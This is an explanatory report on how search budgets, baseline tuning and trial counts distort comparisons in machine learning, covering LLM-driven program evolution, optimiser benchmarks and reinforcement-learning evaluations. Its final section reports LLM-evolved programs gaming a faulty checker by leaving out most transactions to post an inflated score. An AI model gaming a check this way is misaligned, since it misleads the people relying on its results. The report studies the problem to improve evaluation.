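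Domain knowledge improved scores about as much as evolution did. Evolution scored 19 points higher when it started from the fixed-threshold rule, even though that rule scores 0% by definition. The rule's code contains the formula that links signal quality to speed, which the task description leaves out. The expert's rule uses the same formula and easily beat evolution from scratch. In another evolved controller, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari noticed a number that made it overestimate speeds fivefold when the signal was good. Correcting it raised the controller's score in the hardest simulated case from 0.32 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for the expert's rule.

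*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation for why evolution helped here when ShinkaEvolve had gained so little over simple sampling. The researchers gave each of several search methods 600,000 tokens (about $4 of model use) per problem on 40 programming-contest problems. Independent sampling tested 96 programs per problem and scored 1426 points on average, while their version of ShinkaEvolve tested 27 and scored 1402. Simple refinement scored highest, at 1560. In this method, the model writes a program, sees how it did on example cases, revises it for up to six turns and then starts again. ShinkaEvolve tested fewer programs partly because examples from its archive filled almost half of each prompt that asked for a new program.

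So feedback on a single program helped, but a large archive did not. In the mobile-network study, evolution worked more like refinement than like ShinkaEvolve, because the model saw one earlier program at a time. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari did not test refinement alone, so it is unclear whether keeping a population of controllers added anything.

Xu and colleagues developed their own method, FlashEvolve, which adds rules to refinement for building on the best program and restarting after a stall. They registered their main comparisons in advance and report no clear gain from these rules. Their evidence that feedback helps is strongest on the 40 main problems, but on ten newer contests independent sampling scored slightly higher than simple refinement, 75.2 against 73.2. ShinkaEvolve might also do better if its developers set it up than it did in this version.

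In these searches, the choice of language model plays a role similar to that of the training recipe. On a ten-problem subset, independent sampling with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1381 for about $6 per problem, while an earlier published result for refinement with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1198 for about $11. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to the model and the test set-up, not the search.

### Language models against classical tuning

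Language models can also choose hyperparameters, as an alternative to the classical search programs that researchers already use. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods, each given 24 hours on one GPU to improve the training of a small language model. The score is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

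| Method | What it could change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | Nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing values | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | The training program | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | The training program | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
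| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 |

TPE's lead over random search fairly measures what the algorithm contributed, because both had the same search space, starting point and training time. Qwen, an open model, did worse than random search when it could only choose values, but much better when it could edit the code, because that gave it a larger space to search. Claude Opus and TPE were effectively tied, and combining a language model with a classical method worked best. The 24-hour limit did not count the time spent running the language models, which favours the methods that used them.

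Language models also seem to bring useful prior knowledge to a search, though some of it comes from people. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model adviser on eight tabular datasets. After one trial, the adviser's accuracy was 88.7%, against 83.7% for random search, but that trial used a default configuration that a person had chosen, before the language model had made any suggestions. Over the next 11 trials, the model's suggestions added 0.4 points on the development data and nothing on the test data. When random search started from the same default, it caught up with the adviser by the fifth trial and was 0.37 points ahead by the twelfth.

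Two other comparisons favour language models. In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting configuration, and 1 means matching the original project's reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407, and the best of three classical methods scored 0.018. However, Huai and colleagues scored the last trial instead of the best one. This puts random search at a disadvantage, because its fifth draw is no better on average than its first. Five trials may also be too few for TPE, since Rodrigues and colleagues note that a common version draws its first ten configurations at random.

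*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes a comparison that avoids both problems. A language model and TPE started from the same configuration and searched the same space, and each was judged by its best trial. The language model reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808. The result comes from only one training set-up, but it suggests that a language model's knowledge can help when trials are scarce.

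### Automated researchers against people

Comparisons between AI agents and human researchers are harder to interpret, because the two sides rarely have the same budget. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that reduce ten types of unwanted behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in small language models. They also collected 30 ideas for addressing seven of these behaviours from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

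| | Agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five agents for up to 48 hours per failure | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Methods scored per failure | About 150 | About 4 |
| Feedback | Scores for their own and each other's methods | None |
| Maximum labour cost per failure | About $960 | About $5,100 |

The labour costs use Chen and colleagues' rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 an hour for a person, and exclude the cost of GPUs. The human researchers had the larger budget, but the agents had far more trials, and only the agents could learn from their results. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass the best human idea. At a steady pace, they would have scored at least 20 methods by then.

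The scoring rule made feedback especially valuable. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. A method also scored zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. An agent could see either problem and fix it on the next attempt, while a researcher had to avoid both without running anything.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they warn that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result. The contest shows that agents with many trials can cheaply beat people's untested ideas, but not that the agents have better ideas. A closer test would compare each agent's first proposal with the human ideas, or let the researchers see how their ideas scored and try again.

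A second experiment in the same paper is better controlled. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, keeping everything else the same. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from a human idea gave no measurable advantage. But the agents in both groups had read a survey of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on one failure, the agents' score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. For that failure, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach people published in 2023. The agents didn't need new human advice partly because they could already draw on a lot of older human work.

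Something similar may explain why agents improve published systems so readily. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight GPUs for 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. On each benchmark, at least one agent succeeded, mostly through familiar steps such as tuning learning rates and enlarging models. The agents' 12 hours added to whatever search the original researchers had done, so the gains show that further search was worthwhile but not that agents search better than people. Extra instructions on generating ideas and managing experiments raised Claude Opus's average improvement from 10.4% to 20.1% with the same time and hardware.

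### When the search earns the credit

An advantage can be attributed to a search algorithm if the algorithm beats a simpler search with the same space, recipe, knowledge and budget. Under these conditions, TPE beat random search in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, and refinement beat independent sampling on Xu's 40 problems. If the simpler search does equally well, the advantage comes from the work of whoever designed the space or wrote the prompt, or just from the number of trials. Automated search may still have been worth using in that case, since random search is also automated and takes little human time.

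Few developers run this test. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that use search to improve their own settings or code for recommending and ranking items. None of them had a random search with an equal budget as a control. The paper also cites evidence that the ranking of search strategies can reverse as the budget changes, so a result at one budget may not hold at another.

The budget also has to include any search that produced the algorithm. Xu and colleagues discuss AIDE85, a programming agent that a stronger model produced by rewriting an earlier agent over 85 rounds. With a limit of $5 per problem, AIDE85 scored 1790 on ten contest problems and the original agent scored 1536. The $5 does not include the cost of the rewriting, which took about eight days.

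## How weak can an under-tuned baseline make a method look?

Under-tuning can make an established method look half as efficient as it is. Most developers of large language models train them with a method called AdamW. On a small model, correcting one of AdamW's hyperparameters can halve the training the model needs, and the developers of many newer methods claim a gain over AdamW of about that size. Researchers have found similar problems in work on text prediction, image generation and mathematical reasoning. Some newer methods still outperform the established ones when both are properly tuned, though usually by less than their developers reported.

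### How the gap arises

People who develop a new method run it many times, and along the way they learn which settings suit it. They have less reason to search on behalf of the older method. They may copy its settings from an earlier paper, or copy its score without running it at all. The measured gain then includes the difference in tuning:

measured gain = true gain + (old method's shortfall − new method's shortfall)

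The true gain is the difference between the scores the two methods would reach after a thorough search. A method's shortfall is the score it loses by running with worse settings than that search would find. If the new method has almost no shortfall, nearly all of the old method's shortfall is counted as progress. Later papers that copy the weak baseline carry its shortfall into their own comparisons.

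Researchers can under-tune a baseline without acting in bad faith. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) describes the extra tuning that a new model receives as "nearly unavoidable during model development".

### Text prediction and image generation

Melis and colleagues retested three networks that predict the next word of a text: the LSTM, a 1997 design that was the usual baseline; the Recurrent Highway Network, a newer human design; and a network found by Zoph and Le's automated search. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and limited each to 24 million weights. The table shows each network's perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of text.

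| Network | Best earlier result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Zoph and Le's searched network | 62.4 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest network, went from last place to first. Its lead over the searched network is small, but Melis and colleagues estimate that a gap of 1.0 is reliable in this set-up. The LSTM led by 3.9 points on a second, larger collection, and the differences were tiny on a third. Another team working at the same time reached 57.3 with an LSTM, so the result doesn't depend on one group's code.

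The LSTM probably gained the most from retuning because the other models had already been tuned more. The Highway Network's developers had tuned it extensively, and Zoph and Le had run a grid search on theirs. The retuned LSTM also had four layers, while the earlier one had two, but the extra layers explain little of the improvement, since a retuned two-layer version reached 59.6. Tuning one version of the LSTM took about 1,500 trials, far more than most researchers would run for a baseline.

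Generative adversarial networks (GANs) had a similar problem. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell those images from real ones. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven versions that differ mainly in how they measure error. They tried 100 random configurations of each version on each of four image collections, then retrained the best ones 50 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

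Most GAN versions reached similar scores with enough search, and a worse version with a large search budget could beat a better one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any version consistently outperformed one from the original GAN paper. However, one newer version, WGAN, had a better average score than the original on all four datasets. The two were nearly tied on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, where lower is better), but WGAN was well ahead on photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0). Tuning therefore explains much of the apparent progress in GANs, but probably not all of it. Repeating the experiments would take one GPU almost seven years, which may be why the developers of individual GANs had not run similar ones.

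### Retuning AdamW

AdamW is an optimiser, the rule that decides how far to shift each weight at every training step. Its update is

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

w is a weight and η is the learning rate. The gradient of a weight measures how the error changes as that weight changes. m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero with a strength set by λ.

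Ranganath's survey of language-model optimisers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), calls AdamW the default baseline for new optimisers. Developers of new optimisers often claim a speedup of 1.4 to 2×, meaning that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much training to reach the same loss (the error in predicting text). Ranganath warns that differences in tuning effort make it hard to tell a better optimiser from a better-tuned baseline.

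Speedups are especially sensitive to tuning because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the arithmetic. If loss L falls with compute C as C^−α, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Estimates of α for language models go as low as 0.05. At that value, settings that raise the loss by 2% make an optimiser look as if it needs 40% more compute.

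*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) is the most thorough test of the claimed speedups. They compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They also varied the amount of training text from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight.

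They tuned each optimiser by coordinate descent, starting near the settings in its original paper. They tried a list of values for one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. Then they moved to the next hyperparameter, and repeated the cycle until no single change helped. This method can miss improvements that need two changes at once, but they tuned every optimiser the same way.

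Wen and colleagues had enough compute to run a full search of this kind for six combinations of model size and training length. For six others that needed more compute, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, they predicted good settings using a formula fitted to the earlier results.

To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size,

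L(D) = αD^−B + β,

where D is the amount of training text and the other symbols are fitted constants. They read off how much text AdamW would need to match a rival's loss and divided it by the amount the rival had used.

Many earlier papers used a very weak baseline. Several teams had taken AdamW's settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is enough to account for an entire claimed speedup of 2×.

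No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the retuned AdamW. The largest speedups came on the smallest model, and the best at 1.2 billion weights was about 1.1×. The newer optimisers also gave no clear benefit on benchmarks at that size. After the longest training runs, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% across ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon, a leading newer optimiser, averaged 67.0%.

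Wen and colleagues point out that the developers of Soap, another newer optimiser, had searched separately for AdamW's best settings. The Soap developers' claim of 1.4× was the published figure closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, as one would expect if weak baselines had inflated the other claims.

### Why shared settings are not fair either

Giving two optimisers identical settings can leave one of them under-tuned. In Wen's tests, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value of 0.1 would under-tune Lion. Another optimiser, Kron, needed about 0.5 and would not have beaten AdamW without it. AdamW's update multiplies the weight decay, λ, by the learning rate, so even two optimisers that need the same overall pull towards zero will need different values of λ if their best learning rates differ.

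Small departures from the best settings were enough to change the ranking of optimisers. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate eliminated its advantage over Mars, another optimiser. The ranking also depended on when the optimisers were compared. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the optimisers' loss curves can cross as it falls, so the one that leads halfway through may not lead at the end.

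Flaws in the training software can also undermine a fair search. The Sophia paper claimed a 2× speedup and tuned AdamW's learning rate properly. However, its program did not fully shuffle the training text, and Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling. In their own set-up, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

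### Two benchmarks that disagree

Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, also compared eleven optimisers, training 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. On their largest ordinary model, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and Mars did best, well ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues, who did not test AdEMAMix, found Muon faster than Mars.

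Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Most of Semenov's experiments on small models used batches of 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which should favour AdEMAMix and Mars because both work partly by averaging out noise.

This explanation fits Mars badly. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with the smallest batches and improved as batches grew. It came second with batches of 262,000 tokens, and again with batches of a million tokens on the 720-million-parameter model.

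Differences in tuning look like a more convincing explanation. Semenov and colleagues chose settings on short runs and reused them for longer ones, and they used results from small models to guide the search on large ones. Their learning rates on the larger models were 0.001 to 0.002, whereas Wen and colleagues searched directly on their 520-million-parameter model and usually found the best values between 0.004 and 0.008. In one sweep by Semenov and colleagues, Soap and an improved version of Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have worked better. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for some layers when using Muon, which improved its results.

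Semenov and colleagues started with a set-up close to one from the original Soap paper, in which Soap had beaten AdamW. When they lowered the final learning rate, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed an extra term from the loss, AdamW came out ahead. The original settings were defaults from popular training software. Even a team that searches for the baseline's best learning rate may leave other settings at poor defaults.

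### Methods that still win

Some newer optimisers still beat AdamW when it is well tuned. AdamW scales the update of each weight separately, while Muon, Soap and Kron treat the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjust them jointly. In Wen's tests, these matrix-based optimisers consistently beat the other optimisers on models of up to 520 million weights, with speedups of around 1.3× over a well-tuned AdamW. Matrix-based methods also had an advantage in AlgoPerf, a competition that covers several kinds of task.

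It is less clear whether the advantage lasts as models grow. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Qiu and colleagues, however, found that Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimiser, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights.

Their explanation is that the new optimisers can be the under-tuned ones. Few people can afford a full search on a large model, so they tune a small model and use a rule to adjust its settings for the large one. Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimiser's learning rate should change with a model's width, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. When they left the settings unchanged, the speedup quickly disappeared. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion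 weights fell below 1.1×, close to what Wen and colleagues had measured at a similar size.

Wen and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each optimiser instead of reusing AdamW's. But for Muon they adjusted only the learning rate as models grew, and AdamW was the only optimiser whose predicted settings they checked with a full search at 1.2 billion weights. In their largest experiments, Muon may therefore have fallen further short of its best performance than AdamW did.

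Qiu and colleagues' 1.4× speedup leaves out the optimiser's own calculations, which can add up to 10% to each step. Including the full 10% would reduce the speedup to about 1.27×. They also trained on the standard 20 tokens per weight, while Wen and colleagues went up to eight times that. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, using a version of Muon, so the method works at large scale, but we can't tell from this how it compares with a well-tuned AdamW there. On present evidence, matrix-based optimisers are a real improvement for small models, but nobody has shown how much of that improvement remains in the largest ones.

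### Reinforcement learning and badly run base models

When researchers train a language model further, the baseline is often the same model before that training. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, for example, the model writes many solutions, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Researchers then report how much the score rose. If they tested the original model with a poor prompt or unsuitable sampling settings, some of the rise may come from training that made up for those choices.

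In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, could shift accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Running the same test on different computers shifted it by up to 8 points. One common test, the 2024 AIME contest, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

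They retested published models with the same software and hardware, choosing good sampling settings for each model. The table gives some of their results, with the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before reinforcement learning | 28.7 ± 4.8% | 84.9 ± 0.3% |
| Open-RS1, trained from R1-Distill | 28.9 ± 6.0% | 85.1 ± 0.8% |
| DeepScaleR, trained from R1-Distill | 37.0 ± 6.6% | 87.8 ± 1.0% |
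| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before reinforcement learning | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 64.3 ± 0.5% |
| Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math | 28.0 ± 3.1% | 79.4 ± 0.3% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Most other models trained from R1-Distill also gained little, with DeepScaleR as the main exception. Reinforcement learning helped much more when it started from Qwen2.5-Math, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or write long solutions, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version still scored higher on MATH-500, at 82.9%.

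Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning in 2025 and found that most reported scores for the original model well below those from its developers or from standardised tests. In several cases the original model, run properly, outscored the trained one. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. It put the original model at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against that baseline, the gain would be about 6 points.

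That calculation compares scores from two different test set-ups, and a better set-up might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues relied on published scores and did not rerun the trained models. Their comparison is good evidence that the papers failed to establish their gains, but weaker evidence that there were no gains. It also suggests that some of this training elicited capabilities the models already had, since better prompts, sampling settings and answer-extraction software could produce similar improvements without changing any weights.

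### When a bug weakens the baseline

In a more recent case, a weak baseline spread through a field without anyone choosing bad settings. Models are usually trained for mathematical reasoning with supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. From 2025, several teams reported better results from "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two stages.

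Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the reported advantage of mixed-policy methods to bugs in shared software. To save memory, a training program often splits a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before it changes the weights. Under certain memory-saving settings, the software used only the first piece and dropped the rest without warning. A second bug gave short and long pieces equal weight when averaging the loss. The first bug was more serious, and it weakened only the baseline because the mixed-policy methods ran on different software that didn't have it.

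Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned baseline's average score on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, with the first bug accounting for most of the difference. The baseline for Prefix-RFT, a mixed-policy method, came from an earlier paper and inherited its errors. The team behind SRFT, another mixed-policy method, had used a larger batch and a learning rate one-tenth of what other teams used. When Limozin and colleagues switched to the other teams' settings, SRFT's lead over fine-tuning alone fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

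With these problems corrected, the two-stage method scored 57.0 on mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 3.8 points above the best published mixed-policy result. A shortened version also beat every mixed-policy method on these tests, using about half the compute of one of them. With Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, the two-stage method led by 22.2 points.

The Llama figure probably overstates the gap between the methods. Three of the five mixed-policy results came from papers that used a simpler prompt, and Limozin and colleagues ran the other two with their original hyperparameters instead of retuning them for Llama. With the Qwen model, SRFT also remained ahead on tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 against 59.9. Limozin and colleagues add that mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already been properly fine-tuned, which none of the original papers tested.

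## How does the best score change with the number of trials?

The best score a search finds tends to rise with more trials, quickly at first and then more slowly. Some systems come close to their best after two or three trials and others need dozens, so the winner of a comparison can depend on how many trials each side had. Part of the rise is due to luck. The mathematics of the best of n draws covers both effects, and researchers can apply it to trials they have already run to plot a budget curve, which shows the expected best score for each number of trials.

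### The expected best of n trials

Suppose a researcher uses random search and draws n configurations independently from the same search space. Let V be the score of one such configuration. The best of the n scores is at most v only if every one of them is at most v. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)^n

In the same way, the probability that the best score is strictly below v is P(V < v)^n. The difference between the two is the probability that the best score is exactly v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best:

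E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

In an invented example, a random configuration of system E scores 90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 50, while a random configuration of system F scores 75 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 60. The probability that none of n trials of E scores 90 is 0.9^n, so E's expected best score is 90 − 40 × 0.9^n. Likewise, F's is 75 − 15 × 0.5^n.

| Trials for each system | E | F |
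|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 85.1 | 75.0 |
| 50 | 89.8 | 75.0 |

F leads when each gets five trials, and E leads from ten trials on. Someone who can run only five trials should choose F, even though E's best configuration is better than F's.

Unequal budgets distort the comparison in either direction. If E's developer runs 20 trials of E and one of F, the expected gap is 17.6 points in E's favour. With 20 trials each, the gap would be 10.1 points, so the other 7.5 come from F having fewer trials. If F had 20 trials and E had one, F would look 21 points better.

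Any single comparison can also differ a lot from the average. E beats F only if at least one of its trials scores 90, which happens 65% of the time with ten trials each. F would therefore win about one comparison in three, even though E is better on average with that many trials.

### Estimating the curve from real trials

Researchers don't know these probabilities in advance, so *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) estimates them from the trials a researcher has already run. After B trials, the estimate of P(V ≤ v) is the share of the B scores at or below v, and the estimate of P(V < v) is the share strictly below v. Putting these shares into the formula gives an estimate of the expected best score for every n up to B, with no further training. The paper makes no claims about budgets larger than B.

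The method needs independent draws, so it works for random search but not for manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on earlier ones. A researcher who tuned a system by hand can't produce a budget curve this way, even with complete notes.

The estimate also tends to be too low. Suppose five trials scored 50, 55, 60, 70 and 90, and the researcher wants the expected best of two. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and gives 72.6. Averaging the better score over the ten possible pairs of different trials gives 74.5. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the first method underestimates on average whenever the scores vary and n is more than one, and that the second has no such bias. In their simulations, which drew on real document-classification results and used 25 trials per model, the bias led the average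 estimate to rank a simple network above an LSTM at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was actually ahead.

The unbiased method also has a weakness, because when n equals B it returns the highest score seen, which may come from one lucky trial. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) therefore compares three estimators on variance as well as bias. With any of them, the right-hand end of the curve is the least reliable, so it makes sense to run many more trials than the largest budget of interest.

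*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for the whole curve and favours plotting the median best score instead of the mean. The choice can matter, as in the invented example, where E's median jumps from 50 to 90 at seven trials, three trials before its mean overtakes F's.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was ahead after that. The best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Each trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression and 39 seconds on a GPU for the network, so a researcher could run 250 trials of logistic regression in the time of ten trials of the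 network. *Show Your Work with Confidence* recommends multiplying the number of trials by the average compute per trial when models differ in size.

In another experiment, they measured the budget in time and compared three ways of representing words in a classifier. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. With about six hours to a day, it was better to add the output of a pre-trained language model without changing that model. With ten days, it was better to fine-tune the model too. An earlier paper had recommended against fine-tuning, but its advice held only for budgets in the middle range.

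Budget curves can also suggest how much tuning went into a published result. Dodge and colleagues retuned four models from a paper on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline needed an expected two trials to match its published score, while the paper's new model needed 20, which suggests that the baseline had been tuned less. With larger budgets, all four models substantially beat their published scores. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, random search needed 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days, to match the published score. These figures are rough because they depend on the search space that Dodge and colleagues chose, and an expert tuning by hand might have needed fewer trials.

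If the system with the smaller budget wins, the conclusion is safe because giving that system more trials would not change the result, but if the system with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the system, the budget or both. Readers can seldom tell which case they are looking at. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range searched.

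### Why the search space belongs to the method

An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the curve also depends on the range of settings from which configurations are drawn. Suppose E's developer, without changing the system, publishes a narrower range of recommended settings in which half of all configurations score 90. E's expected best score is now 90 − 40 × 0.5^n, and it leads F from the first trial, 70.0 to 67.5.

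*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats that advice as part of the method. It defines an optimiser as an update rule together with a prior, the probability distribution from which a search draws its hyperparameters. Developers usually give only loose guidance, such as keeping a value close to 1, so the people running a benchmark choose their own ranges, often a different one for each task. These choices can favour one optimiser over another. If the prior comes with the optimiser, the people running the benchmark no longer choose the ranges.

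Their procedure is called "expected quality at budget". For each optimiser and task, they trained models with many configurations drawn from the prior and stored the results in a library. To simulate a search with a budget of B trials, they pick B results at random from the library and keep the best. Averaging over many simulated searches gives one point on the budget curve. When they need only the mean and variance, they use the formula from Dodge and colleagues. They correct an error in the printed version, which divides by n instead of by the total number of trials.

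None of the optimisers came with a prior, so Teja S and colleagues built them. They ran random search over wide ranges on a set of benchmark tasks, kept every configuration within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to their values. They left this work out of the budgets because anyone can reuse the priors. However, they tested the optimisers on largely the same tasks, so the curves probably look better at small budgets than they would on a new task.

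Across nine tasks, the most reliable choice at every budget was Adam (the predecessor of AdamW) with only its learning rate tuned. Versions of SGD, an older and simpler optimiser, scored about 20% lower at small budgets and 10% lower at large ones. Tuning all four of Adam's hyperparameters also gave worse results at small budgets, though the gap narrowed to 2–3% as the budget grew. The larger search space includes everything in the smaller one, so its best configuration can't be worse, but random search takes longer to find it.

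### More runs or longer runs

A researcher using evolutionary search can spend a budget on more independent runs, called seeds, or on more steps within each run, called iterations. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured both. They ran three strategies for evolving programs with a language model, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, for 40 seeds of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. GPT-5 mini proposed all the programs, 8,000 for each strategy on each task. According to Oved and colleagues, papers in this field usually rank methods on a single seed, or at most three.

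They used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of seeds and iterations. For k seeds, they averaged the best score over all groups of k from the 40, which is the unbiased method that Tang and colleagues proposed. The table shows the results after 200 iterations; higher scores are better.

| Task | Seeds | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (serving language models) | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | 26.285 |
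| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | 26.788 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers), thousandths | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| | 40 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | 4,766 |
| | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 1 | 2.6141 | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | 2.6360 | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn (a geometry problem), hundredths | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | 3.039 |
| | 40 | 3.523 | 3.388 | 3.498 |

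The winner changed on two of the five tasks. On Cloudcast, EvoX was last with one seed and first with 40. On the Heilbronn problem, it overtook AdaEvolve. The full ranking stayed the same only on circle packing, where EvoX and AdaEvolve were almost tied.

The best way to divide a budget between seeds and iterations also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve stopped improving after 40 iterations, so the remaining 160 would have been better used on new seeds. Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best split without running the whole grid.

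The one-seed figures are averages over 40 runs, so they are fairly dependable. The 40-seed figures are less dependable, because each is the highest score from a single group of 40 runs. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast could come from one lucky run. The experiment is strong evidence that rankings from one seed are unreliable, but it doesn't establish which strategy is best with 40 seeds.

### A top score from a faulty checker

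AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 on transaction scheduling was more than four times any earlier result. The task is to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish as soon as possible. The official checker looked for repeated or invalid entries, but not for missing transactions. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one transaction from each workload. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions in one workload. Only EvoX's best program scheduled all 300.

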